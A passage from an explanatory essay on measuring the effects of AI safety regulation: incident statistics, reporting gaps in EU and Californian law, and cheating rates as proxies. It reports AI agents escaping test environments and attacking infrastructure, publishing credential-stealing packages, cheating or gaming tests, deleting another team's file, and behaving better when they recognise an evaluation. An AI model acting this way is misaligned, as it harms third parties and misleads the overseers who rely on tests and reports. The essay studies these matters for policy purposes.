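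A rollout with more steps would track the technology more closely, but each group would contain fewer regions, so each estimate would be less precise. This matters less with employers because there are many more of them. A regulator could audit a new random group of 500 employers every six months and learn each time whether audits still found and fixed the faults of the latest hiring tools.

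## What could be learned about safety

Regulators can run trials on faults in hiring software because such faults are common. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, and most study designs need more incidents than a single country is likely to have.

### Why 68 incidents are needed

Suppose a government uses a lottery to put half of all AI deployments under a safety rule. If the rule has no effect, each serious incident is equally likely to occur in either group, so the regulated group's share of incidents averages 1/2. If the rule halves serious incidents, the regulated group has one for every two in the other group, and its share averages 1/3. Testing the rule is therefore like testing whether a coin lands heads half the time or a third of the time.

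With n incidents in total, the standard deviation of the share is √(1/2 × 1/2)/√n = 0.5/√n if the rule does nothing, and √(1/3 × 2/3)/√n = 0.471/√n if it works. To be significant at the 5% level, the share has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below 1/2. For a statistical power of 80%, that cut-off also has to be 0.84 standard deviations above 1/3. The gap between 1/2 and 1/3 must be wide enough for both:

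1/2 − 1/3 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471)/√n

This gives √n = 8.26 and n = 68. Researchers would expect about 23 of these incidents in the regulated group and 45 in the other. If the two groups together had six serious incidents a year, the trial would take more than 11 years. A rule that prevented only a fifth of incidents would require about 630 incidents, which would take nearly 90 years if the unregulated group had four a year.

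The number of firms doesn't appear in the formula, so adding firms to the trial helps only if they have incidents. A comparison of equal periods before and after a uniform rule also needs 68 incidents. With eight incidents a year before the rule and four a year after it, researchers would need almost six years of data from each period. If developers released a new generation of models every four months, they would release 17 generations during the second period.

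The incidents also have to be independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. For this calculation, their actions count as one incident because they shared the same cause.

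### When no catastrophe has happened

For the worst harms, the number of recorded events may be zero. Zero events still provide an upper limit on the risk. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

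A country that has gone 30 years without an AI catastrophe could still face a risk of up to 10% a year. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. The paper says the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The rule of three is too rough for nine trials, but the exact formula shows that, at 95% confidence, nine successful launches were compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28%.

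Another problem with a trial among AI developers is that a catastrophe would harm people whether or not the rule applied to their AI supplier. If an unregulated developer's model helped someone start a pandemic, the regulated developers' customers would get ill too. The two groups of customers would suffer almost the same harm, even if the rule had made the regulated developers much safer.

Researchers could instead record whose model caused each catastrophe, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If three of six came under a rule that halved each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%, there would be a 96% chance that none of the six caused one in ten years. If one did, the probability that it was an unregulated developer would be 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the rule had no effect, so even a catastrophe would provide little evidence about the rule.

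### Recorded incidents can rise while true incidents fall

Less extreme incidents are easier to count, but only if someone reports them:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share reported

A safety law often includes a duty to report, so it can change both numbers on the right at once. In this invented example, a law makes AI safer and the official figures get much worse:

| | Year before the law | Year after | Change |
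|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% | three times as high |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 90 | +125% |

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If a law fines companies for incidents, they may hide more of them, and recorded incidents can fall while the actual number rises.

The best remedy is to introduce the reporting duty a few years before the safety rule. Once companies are used to reporting, the share of incidents they report should be fairly stable, so a later change in the figures is more likely to reflect a change in how many incidents actually occur. This works only if the safety rule doesn't give companies a new reason to report incidents or hide them.

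Researchers can also use a second list of incidents to estimate what share companies report. Suppose companies report 90 incidents, and journalists and security researchers independently discover 50 from the same year, including 30 that companies reported. Companies then reported 30 of the 50, or 60%, so the true total is about 90/0.6 = 150. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, large incidents are more likely to be on both lists, and a company may report an incident only because a journalist has found it. Both problems make the estimated total too low.

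### Gaps in European and Californian reporting rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the attack on Hugging Face might not count.

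The European Commission's guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches count too, but the guidelines aren't binding. It is also unclear how far the duty covers models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. So the AI Office received reports of one or two of these three incidents.

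Reports can also arrive late. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Some of their edits date from May, but the public learned of the incident only around the start of September. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months. Because of such delays, the most recent months in any count of incidents will look safer than they were.

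California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has higher thresholds. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report catastrophic harm, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives them to get around their controls, they must report it only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law applies only to models above its compute threshold. LawAI concludes that the law would often not cover an agent that escaped from its test environment and carried out a cyberattack.

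The governor has ordered state officials to recommend a broader definition. LawAI wants it to include cyberattacks by models and any circumvention of a developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would give regulators much better information, but the number of recorded incidents would jump in the year of the change even if models had become no more dangerous. The state could avoid a break in the figures by classifying each incident under both definitions for several years. Outside researchers couldn't do this, because the law gives the public only an annual summary.

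### When a proxy predicts harm

Since serious incidents are so rare, regulators will mostly have to rely on proxy outcomes. A simple equation shows what this requires:

effect on harm = k × effect on proxy + d

Here k is the amount by which harm changes when the rule changes the proxy by one unit, and d is the rule's effect on harm through every other route. A proxy is a good guide if researchers know k, k stays the same under the rule, and d is zero or known.

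A correlation between the proxy and the harm isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The drugs did harm through another route, so d was large and had the opposite sign.

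Near misses are an attractive proxy because they have much in common with accidents and happen more often. If there were 100 near misses for each serious incident, a country with six serious incidents would have 600 near misses a year, and researchers would collect 68 in about six weeks. However, some safety measures change the ratio. An automatic shutdown that stops an agent at the last moment turns accidents into near misses, so near misses could rise because the rule was working. LawAI recommends that California require developers to report near misses, and that the EU clarify whether its rules already cover some of them. It also points out that aviation protects people from sanctions when they report, so fear of punishment has less effect on the share reported.

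Compliance is easier to measure than near misses but is weaker evidence about harm, since a company can file a risk assessment and change nothing else. Audit findings are somewhat better evidence, but they depend on the auditors. In New York, state auditors found far more potential violations of the hiring-algorithm law than the city had found at the same companies. A regulator that hires better auditors can find more faults even if companies have fewer. Audit findings are therefore comparable over time only if the auditors choose companies at random and keep the same methods.

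### Cheating rates in safety tests

Tests of AI models produce results within days, which makes them the fastest proxy. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

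The argument for using these rates as a proxy is the headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Some evidence supports it. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. But a low cheating rate doesn't imply safety in general. Google's newest models did comparatively well on a different Gray Swan test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent.

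Nobody has yet estimated k for cheating rates, meaning how many serious incidents a country would avoid if the rate fell by one percentage point. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Two rates this uncertain would have to differ by nearly 7 percentage points for the test to detect the difference reliably. The test easily separates the best models from the worst, but it could miss the effect of a rule that halved Opus 5.5's rate.

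The results also depend on what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its ability, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it never used the program in five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but the change is far too large to be chance. An AI rule that led developers to write clearer instructions could therefore reduce measured cheating without changing the models.

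The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by AI models in its own cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that attempts did not become consistently more or less common as capability increased. AISI used another AI model to search the records, and treats the results as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. If later models cheat in ways that are harder to detect, measured cheating could fall while actual cheating rises, just as recorded incidents can fall when companies hide them. Undetected cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this could become a larger threat to AI testing as models improve.

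### Training to the test

A proxy becomes less reliable once a rule rewards developers for improving it. Suppose researchers find that, across existing models, a cheating rate one percentage point lower is associated with two fewer incidents per million users. A new rule then requires low cheating rates, and developers reduce them from 20% to 5%. Based on the earlier relationship, researchers would expect 30 fewer incidents per million users. But if 10 of the 15 points came from training models on tasks that resemble the test, only 5 points reflect a real change in behaviour, and there are only 10 fewer incidents. This is a form of the Lucas critique, because researchers estimated the relationship when developers had less reason to train for the test.

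Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This prevents memorisation, but developers can still write similar tasks and train on them. A regulator could check for this with a second test that developers don't know about. If cheating fell by 15 points on the known test and by 5 on the secret one, about two-thirds of the improvement would be specific to the known test.

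Even a secret test can mislead if a model recognises it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* compared two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
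| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the sentence, the newer model appears to cheat 87% less than the older one, but without it the reduction is only 40%. A regulator who relied on the 87% figure would overestimate the improvement by more than a factor of two. The experiment took a few days and used one task, and its author calls the results tentative.

Anthropic's own audits also found signs of this. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes behaviour. Without that information, researchers can't correct for the effect. If awareness makes models behave better, some of any improvement in test results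 between generations may come from newer models recognising tests more often.

### Which harms suit trials

Trials are practical for harms that are common, limited and reversible. Suppose that one bank customer in 1,000 falls victim to fraud with AI-generated voices each year. To test a rule that banks must delay large payments to new recipients, a regulator could apply it to a random half of customers. If the rule halved fraud, a one-year trial with about 91,000 customers would produce the necessary 68 cases. Detecting a reduction of a fifth would take about 700,000 customers, which is still feasible for a large bank. Criminals might switch to the unprotected half, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. Hiring errors are also common enough for a trial, as the proposed audit trial showed.

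A country can't run such a trial for catastrophes, so regulators have to judge a rule by whether it blocks a known path to harm. For a rule that requires developers to isolate their test environments, they could break the risk into steps:

P(serious damage) = P(agent tries to get out) × P(it succeeds, if it tries) × P(serious damage, if it gets out)

If these three probabilities are 5%, 10% and 1%, the risk is 1 in 20,000 test runs. If better isolation reduces the second to 2%, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. Engineers can measure the first two probabilities in repeated experiments that assign isolation at random. AISI describes a case in which a model ran code on an outside service while trying to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure. This case shows that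 isolation can matter, but a single case can't show how often it does.

The multiplication can exaggerate the benefit. Better isolation mostly stops the less capable agents, so the agents that still get out may be more dangerous than before, which would raise the last probability above 1%. The calculation also leaves out paths to harm that nobody has thought of.

Regulators can also learn from other industries. Random inspections reduced injuries in American workplaces, which is some reason to expect AI inspections to help. The analogy is weakest where an AI model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, since inspecting a faulty machine doesn't make it work better.

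### How much evidence should come before a rule?

Researchers disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is this limited. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason for governments to speed up that work. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers could help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

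Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article, arguing that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and that companies control much of the information. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They also say that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong. The historical examples are also selective, because tobacco and fossil fuels did turn out to be harmful. A fair test would include cases in which early warnings were mistaken.

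Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it strengthens the case for process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

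The two groups mostly agree here, since both want governments to produce more evidence. Introducing process rules early also helps statistically, because a reporting duty that starts well before a safety rule provides a baseline. Critics object that such duties are a burden and could lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if a legislature acts because of the information, evidence-based policy is working as it should.

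The disagreement is sharper over expensive rules against catastrophes. If a government waits for observed harm, the rule of three means that it could wait for decades and learn little, and the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. But a government that requires no evidence has no way to choose which imaginable disasters to guard against. A workable standard would have to accept evidence about mechanisms, such as AI systems repeatedly escaping from test environments, before there are mass casualties.

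### Adopting AI slowly when harm is irreversible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when it is worth delaying a technology to learn about its dangers. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of eventually causing a disaster. If it is going to cause one, the disaster arrives at a rate λ per year, and each sector using the technology then suffers damage and has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one.

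Let Q_O and Q_N be the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. The new technology produces αQ_N in a sector and, after a disaster, causes damage of δQ_N there. When the damage is at least as large as the output, a sector should adopt it only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left-hand side is the extra output now. The right-hand side is the yearly chance of a disaster that the sector can't undo, multiplied by everything it would lose in the future. In this model, a sector has reason to wait only because some harm is irreversible. If every sector could switch back, η and the right-hand side would be zero, and a sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

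Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology is disastrous, and assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. They also assume that half of the affected sectors can't switch back and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With the old technology growing at 2% a year, their condition gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted the new one:

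| | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology grows 2.6% a year | 3% | 29% | 77% |
| New technology grows 3.8% a year | 5% | 14% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. A faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities. The reverse is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

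The figures depend on rough guesses, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions. The figures also depend on the assumption that the disaster's arrival rate stays constant as the technology improves. If more capable AI models are dangerous in new ways, years without a disaster with older models are less reassuring than the calculation implies.

The most important assumption is that society learns equally fast no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers the case where regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. This argument fits hiring software, because its errors appear only when employers use it and they can stop using it.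 It fits less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because developers can test for that ability before release and nobody can reverse a pandemic.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on using the technology can slow them down, but a tax at the same rate everywhere, such as a token tax, can't change the order in which sectors adopt it. The sectors that would suffer least themselves still adopt it first, even if they would do the most harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. In such cases, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can work better than a uniform tax, although regulators would have to know in advance which sectors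 those are.
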